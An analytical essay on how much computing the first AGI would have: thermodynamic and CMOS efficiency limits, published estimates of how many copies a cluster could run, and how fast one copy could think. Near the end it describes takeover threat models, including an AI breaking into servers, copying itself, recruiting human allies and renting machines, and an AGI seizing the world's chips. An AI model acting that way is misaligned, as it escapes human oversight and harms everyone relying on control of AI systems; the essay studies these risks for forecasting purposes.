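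All of these systems use far more energy than the Landauer minimum, even allowing for the many erasures in each operation. Five hundred erasures require at least 0.0014 fJ, and a Rubin chip uses about 70,000 times that for an eight-bit operation. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that individual logic gates use 1,000 to a million times the minimum per switch. Cannell argues that most of this gap is unavoidable.

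### Why Cannell thinks the brain is near the limit

Cannell starts with reliability. Heat jostles particles at random, so a computer needs an energy barrier to hold a bit in place. The chance that noise flips the bit is roughly

α = e^(−E/kT)

where E is the bit's energy. If E is only kT ln 2, the chance is one half and the bit is useless. At 1 electronvolt (eV), or 1.6×10⁻¹⁹ J, it is about 10⁻¹⁷. A processor with ten billion transistors can make more than 10¹⁸ switches per second, so it needs error rates at least that low. A reliable bit therefore costs over 50 times the Landauer minimum.

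Cannell also holds that a synapse does much more than flip a bit, because it multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength and represents the result as an amount of electric charge. The random variation in a count of N charged particles grows as the square root of N, so telling apart 2^β levels takes about 2^(2β) particles, or about 65,000 for eight-bit precision. At roughly 0.1 eV per particle, one multiplication uses about 1 fJ, and the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second use 0.1 to 1 W.

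Wiring adds at least as much. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and counts about 1 eV for passing a bit from one tile to the next. That comes to roughly 100 fJ per bit per millimetre, which is close to what engineers measure on real chips. The brain has about a billion metres of wiring. If each stretch carries 10 bits per second, the wiring uses another watt.

These minimums add up to a watt or two. By this estimate, the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best that a conventional computer of its size could do. Cannell thought the graphics chips of 2021 were within a factor of 10 to 100 of their own limit. If brains are near the limit, most of the possible improvement in hardware will already have been made when the first machine matches them. If brains instead used a million times more energy than they needed to, hardware could still become a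 million times more efficient after that point, and an AGI might make decades of such progress in a short time.

### The replies and the prize

A forum reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes every step. It points out that erasing a bit does not have to turn the energy holding it in place into heat. In principle, even a device that almost never makes a mistake can recover most of that energy and dissipate only kT ln 2 for each bit erased.

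The forum user DaemonicSigil simulated a way to do this. The procedure slowly lowers the barrier between the two states, lets the particle that stores the bit wander, and then gradually raises the energy of the unwanted state. It erased a bit using about 0.8 kT of energy on average, with an error probability of 10⁻¹⁵, but took around 1,200 times as long as the particle's typical jump between states.

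Published research also suggests that reliable, low-energy erasure is possible but hard. In *Refining Landauer's Stack* (2020), Wimsatt, Boyd and colleagues studied devices whose controls follow the same sequence whether run forwards or backwards. Reliable erasure in these devices takes far more energy than Landauer's minimum, and the energy needed grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. They conclude that engineers should develop controls without that symmetry. *Designing the Optimal Bit* (2017) gives speed as a partial reason why practical devices stay far above the minimum, and mentions John von Neumann's suggestion that long-term storage also raises their energy use. Cannell's 1 eV therefore fairly describes the computers people build, but it isn't a physical limit.

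The reply also objects that computers don't have to multiply with analog signals. It puts the minimum for a digital eight-bit multiplication below 0.32 eV, compared with about 6,000 eV for Cannell's analog version. That minimum is based on only the sixteen input bits. With Carlsmith's 500 erasures it would be about 9 eV, still hundreds of times less than Cannell's figure. Cannell answered that the reply had not analysed any workable multiplier or the wiring it would need.

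According to the reply's discussion of wiring, moving a bit requires no minimum energy, because it doesn't erase the bit. For example, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Light and superconductors can also carry signals with little loss. Cannell had already considered and rejected both for the short connections inside a chip, because light's wavelength is about a thousand times too large and superconductors are impractical.

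Another forum member offered $250 for a careful check of Cannell's technical claims. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports that four people eventually won $150 each, and that Cannell helped pay for the prizes. The organiser, a layman in the subject, rewarded new technical arguments and did not judge who was right.

The most damaging entry was the user spxtr's calculation for a 100-metre coaxial cable. Ege Erdil, another winner, had first suggested testing Cannell's minimum on a real cable. If 1 W of signal goes in at 5 gigahertz, about 0.09 W comes out and the rest becomes heat. Standard communication theory gives such a cable a capacity of about 160 billion bits per second, so it loses about 0.05 fJ per bit per millimetre. That is 1/200 of the 10 fJ that Cannell had given as the minimum.

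Byrnes, who also won, explained that the tile model fails because the voltage on a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises almost simultaneously along its whole length. No bit passes from one tile to the next, so Landauer's limit does not apply at each step. The organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it and called the tile model "likely invalid".

Cannell's wiring figure still describes present chips. A coaxial cable is far too thick to connect transistors, and spxtr attributed the 10 to 100 fJ per millimetre on real chips to various engineering constraints. Moving data also takes a lot of energy in the running example. Ho and colleagues list about 5,000 fJ for reading one bit from a computer's main memory, or 40,000 fJ for a one-byte parameter. The two operations that use the parameter take about 700 fJ on an H100. If 300 tokens share each reading,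 the energy for reading falls to about 130 fJ per token.

Cannell conceded that he should have said "limits for conventional computation", and said he had never meant to rule out more exotic machines. The brain may not be near even the conventional limit. Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit and is probably very far from theoretical limits. He contrasted the neuron with the ribosome, the cell's protein-building machine, which comes within about a factor of 100 of Landauer's bound. Riedel also thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near that bound, and gave Open Philanthropy the example of cells that use billions of molecules to convey about five bits.

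### Does an efficient brain rule out a fast takeoff?

If Cannell is right about the brain, evolution found a very good design for an organ that has to run on 20 W and fit inside a skull. A data centre that draws a gigawatt has 50 million times as much power. Even if its chips were a thousand times less efficient than brains, it could do as much computation as 50,000 brains.

Energy is also cheap compared with human labour. A machine that used a thousand times the brain's power would draw 20 kW, which costs about $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cannell largely agrees. He estimated that a brain-sized network on existing chips would need about 1 kW per instance, and noted that human workers cost 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the raw energy they use. Chips cost more than the electricity to run them. Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100 would use about $3,000 of electricity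 over five years, at a time when the chip sold for $30,000.

Cannell's explanation of why the brain is slow also suggests that machines could go faster. He estimates that a brain-like circuit running a thousand times faster than a brain would use about 10 kW. Nobody could cool that inside a head, but data centres routinely cool such loads. The estimate assumes hardware that stores each connection's strength where it does the arithmetic, and today's AI chips don't work that way.

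In the discussion under *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, Cannell said he was arguing against a particular scenario in which an AGI on ordinary graphics chips rewrites its own code and quickly becomes many orders of magnitude more efficient. A critic answered that the gain from rewriting a program would come from needing fewer operations, not from using less energy per operation. This objection seems decisive to me, because a brain that uses little energy per operation could still be running an inefficient algorithm. Cannell argues separately that the brain's algorithms are efficient too, but describes that argument as "softer and less quantitative".

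He also argued that an AGI could not simply get more chips, because NVIDIA made fewer than a million of its best ones a year. That number is out of date, since OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Factory capacity limits how fast the supply can grow, but that limit doesn't depend on how efficient brains are.

### How much more efficient chips could become

Ho and colleagues estimated the limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current processors. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

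energy per operation = switches × energy per switch + wires × length × capacitance per metre × voltage²

Capacitance measures how much charge a wire takes up at a given voltage. Random values were drawn many times from a range chosen for each input.

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Transistor switches per four-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Energy per switch | 3×10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
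| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Capacitance per metre | 2×10⁻¹¹ to 2×10⁻¹⁰ F |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

The lowest number of switches is based on a compact four-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time. The highest allows for the control circuits that a real processor needs. Some of the other ranges are generous. The range for capacitance per metre includes a tenfold reduction, although capacitance per metre has hardly changed since 2007. The voltage range includes 0.1 V, although some earlier work found that circuits use the least energy at about 0.2 V. Below that, they run so slowly that the energy lost to leakage during each operation outweighs the saving from the lower voltage.

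The central estimate of the limit is 4.7×10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, or about 0.2 fJ each. Converted to sixteen-bit operations, that is about 200 times as efficient as the H100. The estimate could be off by roughly a factor of five either way, so the possible gain over the H100 ranges from 40-fold to 1,000-fold. Rubin is not much closer to the limit, since it uses 36 fJ per four-bit operation, about 170 times the estimated minimum. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of graphics chips. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years.

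The remaining improvement for conventional chips is therefore probably closer to Cannell's factor of 10 to 100 than to a factor of a million. But a chip at this limit would use only a hundredth of the 20 fJ per operation that the brain uses if it does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If the brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the two would use about the same energy per operation. Whether the brain is close to the limits of silicon thus depends mainly on the estimate of how much computation it does.

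Other kinds of hardware might get closer to the physical limits. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) argues for analog, brain-like or hybrid accelerators that use roughly 1 to 100 fJ per operation. It concedes that graphics chips and similar processors are still better suited to the large-scale arithmetic of training. Rubin's energy per operation at its peak four-bit rating is already within that range, though the comparison is loose because the paper's range is not specific to four-bit arithmetic.

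Reversible computing would avoid Landauer's limit by not erasing information. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run each step backwards. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* traces the design of such algorithms to Charles Bennett's work in 1973. In Bennett's method, the computer works out an answer, copies it, and then runs the calculation in reverse to return the rest of its memory to its starting state without erasing anything.

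Physicists disagree about how much energy this would save. Wolpert thinks that a machine people want to use again must eventually erase everything it stored, which cancels the benefit. Riedel answers that most interesting calculations need far more memory for working than for input and output, so erasing only the input and output would still save a great deal. He estimates that one of Bennett's later methods would slow a computation by a factor of two or three. Running the computation backward, as Bennett proposed, seems to answer Wolpert's objection for the working memory. But Riedel sees no point in switching while chips dissipate thousands of kT per operation for other reasons. Cannell described reversible computing as a field of little more than one researcher and some graduate students. Ho and colleagues leave reversible designs out of their estimate because such designs are so hard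 to build with CMOS.

### What an AGI could change on its first cluster

The 100,000 H100s in the running example draw 70 MW at full power, not counting cooling. An AGI running on them could lower their clock speeds to save some energy, and it could write programs that need fewer operations or read memory less often. It couldn't shorten the wires inside the chips or add four-bit arithmetic units, which the H100 lacks. The 200-fold gain that may remain in CMOS would become available only as factories produced new chips, and reversible computing would require a new kind of chip. The speed of light, the power supply and the cooling limit the cluster from the start.

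## How many copies the first system's chips could run

The number of copies a cluster can run is the arithmetic it does each second divided by the arithmetic one copy needs each second:

copies = (peak FLOP/s × utilization) ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second per copy)

In the running example, a utilization of 20 per cent leaves 4×10¹⁹ useful FLOP/s. At 4×10¹¹ FLOP per token, the cluster produces 10⁸ tokens per second, or 8.6 trillion a day. Twenty per cent is near the middle of the 5 to 30 per cent range that Epoch AI uses for OpenAI's chips. Utilization is low because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

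The number of copies depends on how many tokens an AGI needs to do one person's work, which is hard to estimate. One approach is to match the speed of human thought, which Epoch AI puts at about 380 words per minute, or a little over 8 tokens per second. Another is to count the tokens a model uses on a real job. The AI evaluation organization METR has tested models on software tasks with known human completion times. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. A third approach is to allot each copy as much computation as a human brain performs, without counting tokens.

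| What one worker needs | Workers the example cluster could run |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens per second | 10 million |
| 0.8 million tokens per working day | 11 million |
| 8 million tokens per working day | 1 million |
| A brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 40,000 |

The highest figure is more than 250 times the lowest, mainly because the example model does only 1/250 of a brain's estimated arithmetic when it writes ten tokens per second. A small part of the gap comes from working hours, since the 40,000 brains could work 24 hours a day and do as much as 120,000 people on eight-hour shifts.

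Both kinds of estimate have a serious weakness. The token counts come from tasks that current models can already do. They leave out the tasks that GPT-5 fails however long it thinks, which are the ones that separate it from an AGI. The ratio of human to machine tokens also varies by task. GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a person would need at thinking speed, but uses more than a person on METR's software tasks. The brain figure could be far off in either direction, since Carlsmith's main range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives from 4 million copies down to 400.

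Memory also limits the number of copies. Ten million copies on the example cluster would have 0.8 GB each, before subtracting the memory needed for the parameters. In a standard design, each of the model's 100 layers stores two sets of 12,288 values for every token the model is processing. At one byte per value, that is about 2.5 MB per token, so 0.8 GB would hold only about 330 tokens. Newer designs reduce this storage tenfold or more, but each copy would still have room for only a few pages of text. The operator could instead run 2.5 million copies at 40 tokens per second, which would produce the same total amount of text and give each copy four times the memory. Total tokens per second is therefore a better measure of the cluster than the number of copies.

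### Why training leaves room for so many copies

Suppose a developer trains a model with N parameters on D tokens over T seconds. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the cluster must do 6ND/T useful FLOP/s. Running the model takes 2N FLOP per token. At the same utilization, the cluster can then produce

tokens per second = (6ND/T) ÷ 2N = 3D/T

The size of the model cancels out. What matters is how much text the model learned from and how quickly it got through it.

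In 2023, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of GPT-4 could run on the chips used to train it. He assumed a training run of 3×10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days and a model with 500 billion parameters, which implies about 10 trillion tokens of text, or about 1 million tokens per second. Running a model takes a third of the arithmetic of training it, so the same chips could process about 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies at ten tokens per second each. Davidson expected each new generation to use ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which would give 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

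The number of copies is thus large because current models learn inefficiently. If an AGI learned as people do, from thirty years of experience at ten tokens per second, and its developer compressed those years into 100 days of training, the same formula implies that the training cluster could run only about 330 copies. The cluster would also be far smaller.

Doubling a model's size halves the number of copies that a given set of chips can run. Developers choose the size partly based on how much compute they have for training. A common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of training compute is to use about 20 tokens per parameter, so training a model with N parameters takes about 120N² FLOP. Under that rule, a developer with four times as many chips can train a model twice as large in the same time and run twice as many copies of it. A developer who instead trains for four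 times as long on the same chips also gets a model twice as large, but can run only half as many copies.

The example model is smaller than the cluster could train. In 100 days, at 40 per cent of their sixteen-bit speed, the 100,000 chips could do 3.5×10²⁶ FLOP of training. The rule would then suggest a model with 1.7 trillion parameters, and the cluster could run 1.2 million copies of it at ten tokens per second. Many developers train smaller models on more text than the rule recommends, because smaller models take less compute to run. The cluster could run more than 1.2 million copies of such a model.

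### Published estimates

The best-known estimate is in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, on his blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky argued that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for a year. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ FLOP and that one copy would need 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the training compute could run a single copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. He compared the number of copies to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and argued that so many AIs with ordinary human abilities would be dangerous even if none was superintelligent.

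Both of Karnofsky's inputs raise his estimate of the number of copies. His training run uses almost 3,000 times the compute the example cluster could supply in 100 days, and he assumed that each copy needs a tenth of the central estimate in the forecasting report he was using. With the example cluster's training run and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per copy, the same division gives about 11,000 copies running for a year.

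In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that perhaps 100 million human-equivalents could run soon after AGI, and that before long they would run at ten or more times human speed. He assumed that the cost of a token would stay roughly flat as models improved, noting that GPT-4 was cheaper to use in 2024 than GPT-3 had been at its release. He also used a low estimate of human thinking speed, 100 tokens per minute. With Davidson's figure of ten tokens per second, Aschenbrenner's count would be one-sixth as large.

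In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeats his 2024 prediction that the resources used to train a powerful AI will be able to run "millions of instances" of it at 10 to 100 times human speed, on clusters of the size projected for about 2027. That is equivalent to at least tens of millions of people working at normal speed. To convey the danger, he asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner.

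Epoch AI estimated how many workers OpenAI's chips could have supplied in the autumn of 2025, on tasks that GPT-5 could do. OpenAI then had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, these could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate calculation from ChatGPT's 4 billion daily messages gave about 20 trillion, and Epoch AI settled on a median of 19 trillion. That would be enough for 80 million workers at human thinking speed, or 2.4 to 24 million at the token rates from METR's tasks. The combined estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI contrasts this with a brain-based estimate of about 100,000 for the same chips.

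The most detailed forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research becomes automated during 2027. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expects the leading company to run 300,000 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model at 230 tokens per second in early 2027. By the end of that year he expects 600,000 copies of a 2-trillion-parameter model at 430 tokens per second, although in his summary he rounds this up to a million copies at 50 times human speed. These copies would use only 6 per cent of the company's computing power. Dean expects much of the rest to go to experiments and producing training data, because a larger number of AI researchers would not have enough chips to test their ideas.

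Dean also calculates how much total output the company would lose by running its copies faster. He imagines 1,000 purpose-built chips, each with 17.8 TB of memory. If each chip holds one model and serves 440 copies, the chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. If the company spreads each model over ten chips and uses it to serve only ten copies, the chips run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each copy is 30 times as fast, but total output falls by a factor of 15.

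The table converts these estimates to a common unit where possible, counting a copy at 100 tokens per second as ten human-equivalents.

| Estimate | Hardware | Human-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | A 10³⁰ FLOP training run | 300 million for a year |
| Davidson, 2023 | GPT-4's training cluster | 300,000 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | The chips expected when AGI arrives | 100 million |
| Dean, 2025 | 6 per cent of one company's chips in 2027 | 7 million, rising to 26 million |
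| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | 7 million |
| Amodei, 2026 | A training cluster of about 2027 | Tens to hundreds of millions |

Most of these estimates use the same formula but differ on how large the cluster will be and how much arithmetic a copy will need. Different assumptions about the arithmetic can change the answer by a factor of more than 100,000 on the same hardware. A cluster that completes a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, in 100 days does 2.3×10²² useful FLOP/s. If the arithmetic per token has grown in step with training since GPT-3, that cluster can run only about 10,000 copies at ten tokens per second. If each copy needs a brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it can run 23 million, and if the developer follows the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, 28 million. If a token takes no more arithmetic than Davidson assumed for GPT-4, it can run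 more than 2 billion.

The lowest of these figures is hard to believe. Under the formula 3D/T, the number of copies stays that low only if developers spend all the extra computing on parameters and none on more training data, and they have increased both. The highest figure assumes that ten thousand times as much training does not make the model any larger, which seems too optimistic for the first version of an AGI, though not for versions a few years later.

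### The chips that developers have now

The stock of chips has grown about as fast as the bolder forecasters assumed. Dean expected the world to have the equivalent of 18 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by then, and that 12 to 16 million of these were probably in operation. The world total roughly tripled during 2025, and Epoch AI expects similar growth in 2026.

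By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI had 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind had 1.58 million, and Anthropic had 1.19 million. These estimates are uncertain, and DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI's total would run about 170 million copies of the example model at ten tokens per second, or 700,000 copies if each needed as much arithmetic as a human brain. Both numbers would be about half as large if half the chips were still serving customers. H100 equivalents are based on peak arithmetic speed, so they overstate the number of copies wherever memory is the tighter limit.

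Counting only the developer's own chips may give too low a number. Steven Byrnes argues that a company whose AGI could do any remote job would earn so much from each chip that it could outbid every other customer for rented computing. If two companies had such systems, they would bid against each other, and the world's cloud computers would end up running AGIs whichever company won. Byrnes therefore thinks the number of copies should be calculated from most of the world's computing, unless the owner is too worried about theft or loss of control to use other people's machines. His account is reasonable over a period of months, but in the first days, existing contracts and the time needed to arrange new ones would keep the AGI mostly on the chips its developer already had.

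### If each task takes very long reasoning

All of the large counts depend on an AGI being able to do a person's work with a modest number of tokens. Since 2024, developers have improved their models partly by letting them reason at length before answering, or try a problem many times. If the first AGI reaches human level only in this way, each copy could need so much computing that few could run at once. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that the more computing each answer takes, the fewer copies the training chips can serve when the model is ready. A system that needs a hundred times as much inference for each task can do only one per cent as many tasks at once on the same chips.

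OpenAI's o3 showed how large the effect can be. In December 2024 the organization ARC Prize tested an early version on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7 per cent with 6 attempts per puzzle, at about $26 per puzzle, and 87.5 per cent with 1,024 attempts, at $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

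At the more expensive setting, o3 generated 57 million tokens per puzzle. The example cluster would finish fewer than two such puzzles per second. If a person takes five minutes per puzzle, the cluster would do the work of about 500 people. With 6 attempts, o3 used 335,000 tokens per puzzle, and the cluster would match about 90,000 people. The number of people that the same chips and model could match therefore depends heavily on how much accuracy the operator requires.

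Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated how many copies of the first AGI a company could run in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, written in late 2024. He supposed that AI would match top human experts in about three years, at ten times their cost. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing that year, or $570,000 per hour. If spending tripled annually, it would reach about $15 million per hour after three years. A human expert costs perhaps $300 per hour, so an AI expert would cost $3,000 per hour, and the company could run about 5,000 at once. Because they work around the clock, Greenblatt counted each as four people, or 20,000 human workers in total.

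Greenblatt's spending forecast has held up so far. It implied $45 billion for 2026, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion. The assumption that AI would cost ten times as much as a person is an illustrative guess. If AI cost the same as a person, the count would be 200,000, and if it cost a hundredth of that, the count would be 20 million.

Greenblatt expected the shortage of copies to be brief, and thought it might last three months or less. He noted that about a year and a half after GPT-4 was trained, GPT-4o mini was about 100 times cheaper and perhaps as capable overall. That is an improvement of roughly 20-fold per year, and he expected AI researchers to speed it up. At 50-fold per year, it would take a year to get from 20,000 human-equivalents to a million.

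When a commenter asked whether such a short delay would matter, Greenblatt said it would, because once costs had fallen, the developer could run much more capable systems for the price of the original expert-level ones. By the time human-level AI was plentiful, he argued, there would also be a smaller number of strongly superhuman AIs. He added that a developer with an expensive expert-level system might get more done by running cheaper, weaker ones, which would make the expert-level population even smaller.

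Since then, prices have fallen at least as fast as Greenblatt supposed. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, report that the cost of a high score on ARC-AGI-1 fell by a factor of 390 in a year, from about $4,500 per puzzle with o3 to about $12 with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5 per cent. They caution that this largely reflects fewer parallel attempts, but the effect on the number of copies is the same whether each token costs less or the model needs fewer attempts. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 then scored 93 per cent for $1.88 per puzzle, less than ARC Prize had paid people.

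Using o3's cheaper setting for the comparison avoids the 1,024 attempts. The forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 per cent for $0.49 per puzzle. At this setting o3 cost $26, so the price fell about 50-fold in eleven months. The post gives o3's cost as $200, which would make the fall 400-fold, but ARC Prize later recalculated o3's cost with a lower price per token. Prices also include profit margins, so they are only a rough measure of the computing used.

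The puzzles are no longer difficult for AI. ARC Prize's *Results* lists several models at 98.5 per cent by November 2026. A defender of the objection could reply that old tests always get cheaper, while tasks AI has only just learned to do remain expensive. Ord considered this version of the objection in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* and found moderate evidence that the hourly cost of AI agents was rising as they took on longer tasks.

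METR's data mostly suggest the opposite. For tasks at the limit of a model's ability, the cost of the AI relative to a person has not risen from one leading model to the next. Among the tasks that models complete, longer ones cost no more relative to human pay than shorter ones. Even when the AI's spending is capped at 1/32 of what a person would cost, the length of task it can complete has doubled about every three months. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also argues, in reply to Ord, that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. It adds that there is little data on how reinforcement learning, the kind of training that teaches models to reason at length, improves with scale.

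Developers can also use long reasoning to make a better model. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes using computing for users' requests from using it during training. In training, the developer lets a model think for a long time, collects the good results, and trains a new model on them. If the new model learns to reach those results directly, the long reasoning is needed only once, and the chips can run many copies afterwards.

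The first AGI could still be expensive, particularly if a developer announces AGI because of a few spectacular results that took a huge number of attempts. But on present evidence, a system that can do most human jobs would probably cost less than the people it replaces fairly soon after it first worked.

### A large first cluster or a small one

How many copies of itself a newly built AGI could run without new chips depends on the share of the world's chips that one copy needs. Suppose the first AGI barely runs on the largest developer's hardware, so that one copy takes all of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100 equivalents. Even if the AGI took over all 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, it could run fewer than ten copies, and almost everyone would notice the takeover. Further growth would depend on new chips and better software. If the developer's chip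 stock tripled and software efficiency rose 20-fold each year, one copy would become 60 after a year and 3,600 after two.

Suppose a small group discovers an efficient, brain-like algorithm on 1,000 H100s, and each copy needs Byrnes's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 20 per cent utilization, those chips do 4×10¹⁷ useful FLOP/s. If learning takes three times as much arithmetic as running the trained system, the group could give the system thirty years of experience in about eight days, and then run 4,000 copies. The world's operating AI chips could run 48 to 64 million. The group would start with far fewer copies than a leading company, but the number could grow more than 10,000-fold on chips that already exist.

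Karnofsky considers a similar situation, in which people deliberately keep human-level AI on a tiny part of the available hardware. He quotes Carl Shulman's description of it as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies, earn money and rent more machines. To an outsider, this might look like a trading firm buying computing power. Karnofsky concludes that keeping the number of AIs low offers little protection if any of them can escape.

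The small-cluster case thus leaves the most room for sudden growth, but it requires a kind of discovery that nobody has yet made. An AGI built the way today's leading models are would start with many copies running on its own cluster. At the end of 2025, if it had started with all of OpenAI's chips, the number of copies could have grown by a factor of at most seven to nine. If its developer had only the 100,000 chips of the running example, the factor would have been at most 120 to 160.

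## How fast a single copy could think

A cluster's total output determines how many copies it can run, but not how fast each one thinks. A copy has to finish each token before it can start the next, and in a dense model each token takes a full pass over the parameters. Idle chips therefore cannot start on later tokens, no matter how many there are.

When a model reads a document, however, all the tokens exist from the start, so the chips can process thousands of them in one pass and use each parameter thousands of times. Patel and Singh (2026) conclude in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that arithmetic limits how fast a model reads a prompt, while memory bandwidth limits how fast it writes. An AGI could therefore read far faster than it could think through a difficult proof.

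### One chip

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, built a model of writing speed that starts with a single chip. Suppose the chip serves b copies at once and produces one token for each:

time per token = the larger of pN/B and 2Nb/C

Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth and C the chip's operations per second. The first term is the time to read all the parameters once, and the second is the time to do the arithmetic for b tokens. The chip can do both at the same time, so the total time is the longer of the two.

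In the running example, reading 200 GB at 3.35 TB/s takes 59.7 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for one token takes 0.2 milliseconds. The model does not fit in one chip's memory, but if it did, a single copy would write about 17 tokens per second.

The two terms are equal when b = pC/(2B), which is about 300 tokens on an H100, the batch size that keeps the chip fully busy. Up to that size, adding copies does not slow the others down. With 600 copies, the arithmetic takes 120 milliseconds and each copy drops to about 8 tokens per second, while the chip's total output stays the same as with 300. *Optimus* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this pattern on the A100, an older NVIDIA chip, with a model of 8 billion parameters. With few requests, the chip used less than 1 per cent of its arithmetic capacity, and its output approached a plateau only at about 512 simultaneous requests.

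### Several chips

An operator can make one copy faster by splitting every layer over n chips, so that each chip reads only 1/n of the parameters. Each chip then has only part of each result, so the chips have to exchange and combine the parts before the next step can begin. A standard layer multiplies by a large grid of parameters four times in succession, and each multiplication needs one such exchange. The example model has 100 layers, so it needs 400 exchanges per token, one after another.

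Erdil arranges the chips in a square grid, so that each exchange involves √n of them. They pass their partial sums around a ring, once to add them up and once to distribute the totals, which takes 2(√n − 1) hops. With 25 chips, for example, five take part in each exchange and it takes eight hops. If the model has L layers with r exchanges each, and a hop takes time t, then for batches of up to 300:

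time per token = 2Lrt(√n − 1) + pN/(nB)

Adding chips lengthens the first term and shortens the second. The total is smallest where its derivative with respect to n is zero:

Lrt/√n = pN/(n²B), which gives n = (pN/(LrtB))^(2/3)

With four exchanges per layer and one microsecond per hop, Lrt is 0.4 milliseconds. Dividing 59.7 by 0.4 gives 149, and 149 to the power of two thirds is about 28.

| Chips | Time spent on exchanges | Time spent reading | Tokens per second |
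|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 59.7 ms | 17 |
| 8 | 1.5 ms | 7.5 ms | 112 |
| 28 | 3.4 ms | 2.1 ms | 180 |
| 100 | 7.2 ms | 0.6 ms | 128 |
| 1,000 | 24.5 ms | 0.06 ms | 41 |

Using 28 times the hardware makes the copy only 11 times as fast, and adding more chips beyond that slows it down. A copy spread over all 100,000 chips in this way would write 4 tokens per second, which is slower than on a single chip. The one-microsecond hop time also applies only to chips that are close together. A hop between cities takes milliseconds.

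### What the result depends on

For large models, the shortest possible time per token is roughly

3 × (Lrt)^(2/3) × (pN/B)^(1/3)

The delay between chips therefore matters more than memory bandwidth. Ten times the bandwidth would raise the example's top speed from 180 to about 460 tokens per second. Making each hop between chips ten times faster would raise it to about 770, using 130 chips.

One Rubin chip, a current model, can hold the whole example model and, with a bandwidth of roughly 20 TB/s, would run it at 100 tokens per second. About nine Rubin chips would give the highest speed, 370 tokens per second. That is only twice the top speed with H100s, although each Rubin chip has six times the bandwidth. Storing the parameters as four-bit numbers would halve the data the chips have to read and raise the top speed to about 500 tokens per second.

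Larger models are slower. Developers tend to increase the number of layers roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters, in which case the formula implies that the time per token grows with the square root of model size. Measurements of Google's PaLM models on Google's own chips fit this closely. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. A dense AGI with 20 trillion parameters, a hundred times the size of the example, would write about a tenth as fast, or 18 tokens per second on H100s. If the first AGI is very large, it may think at close to human speed.

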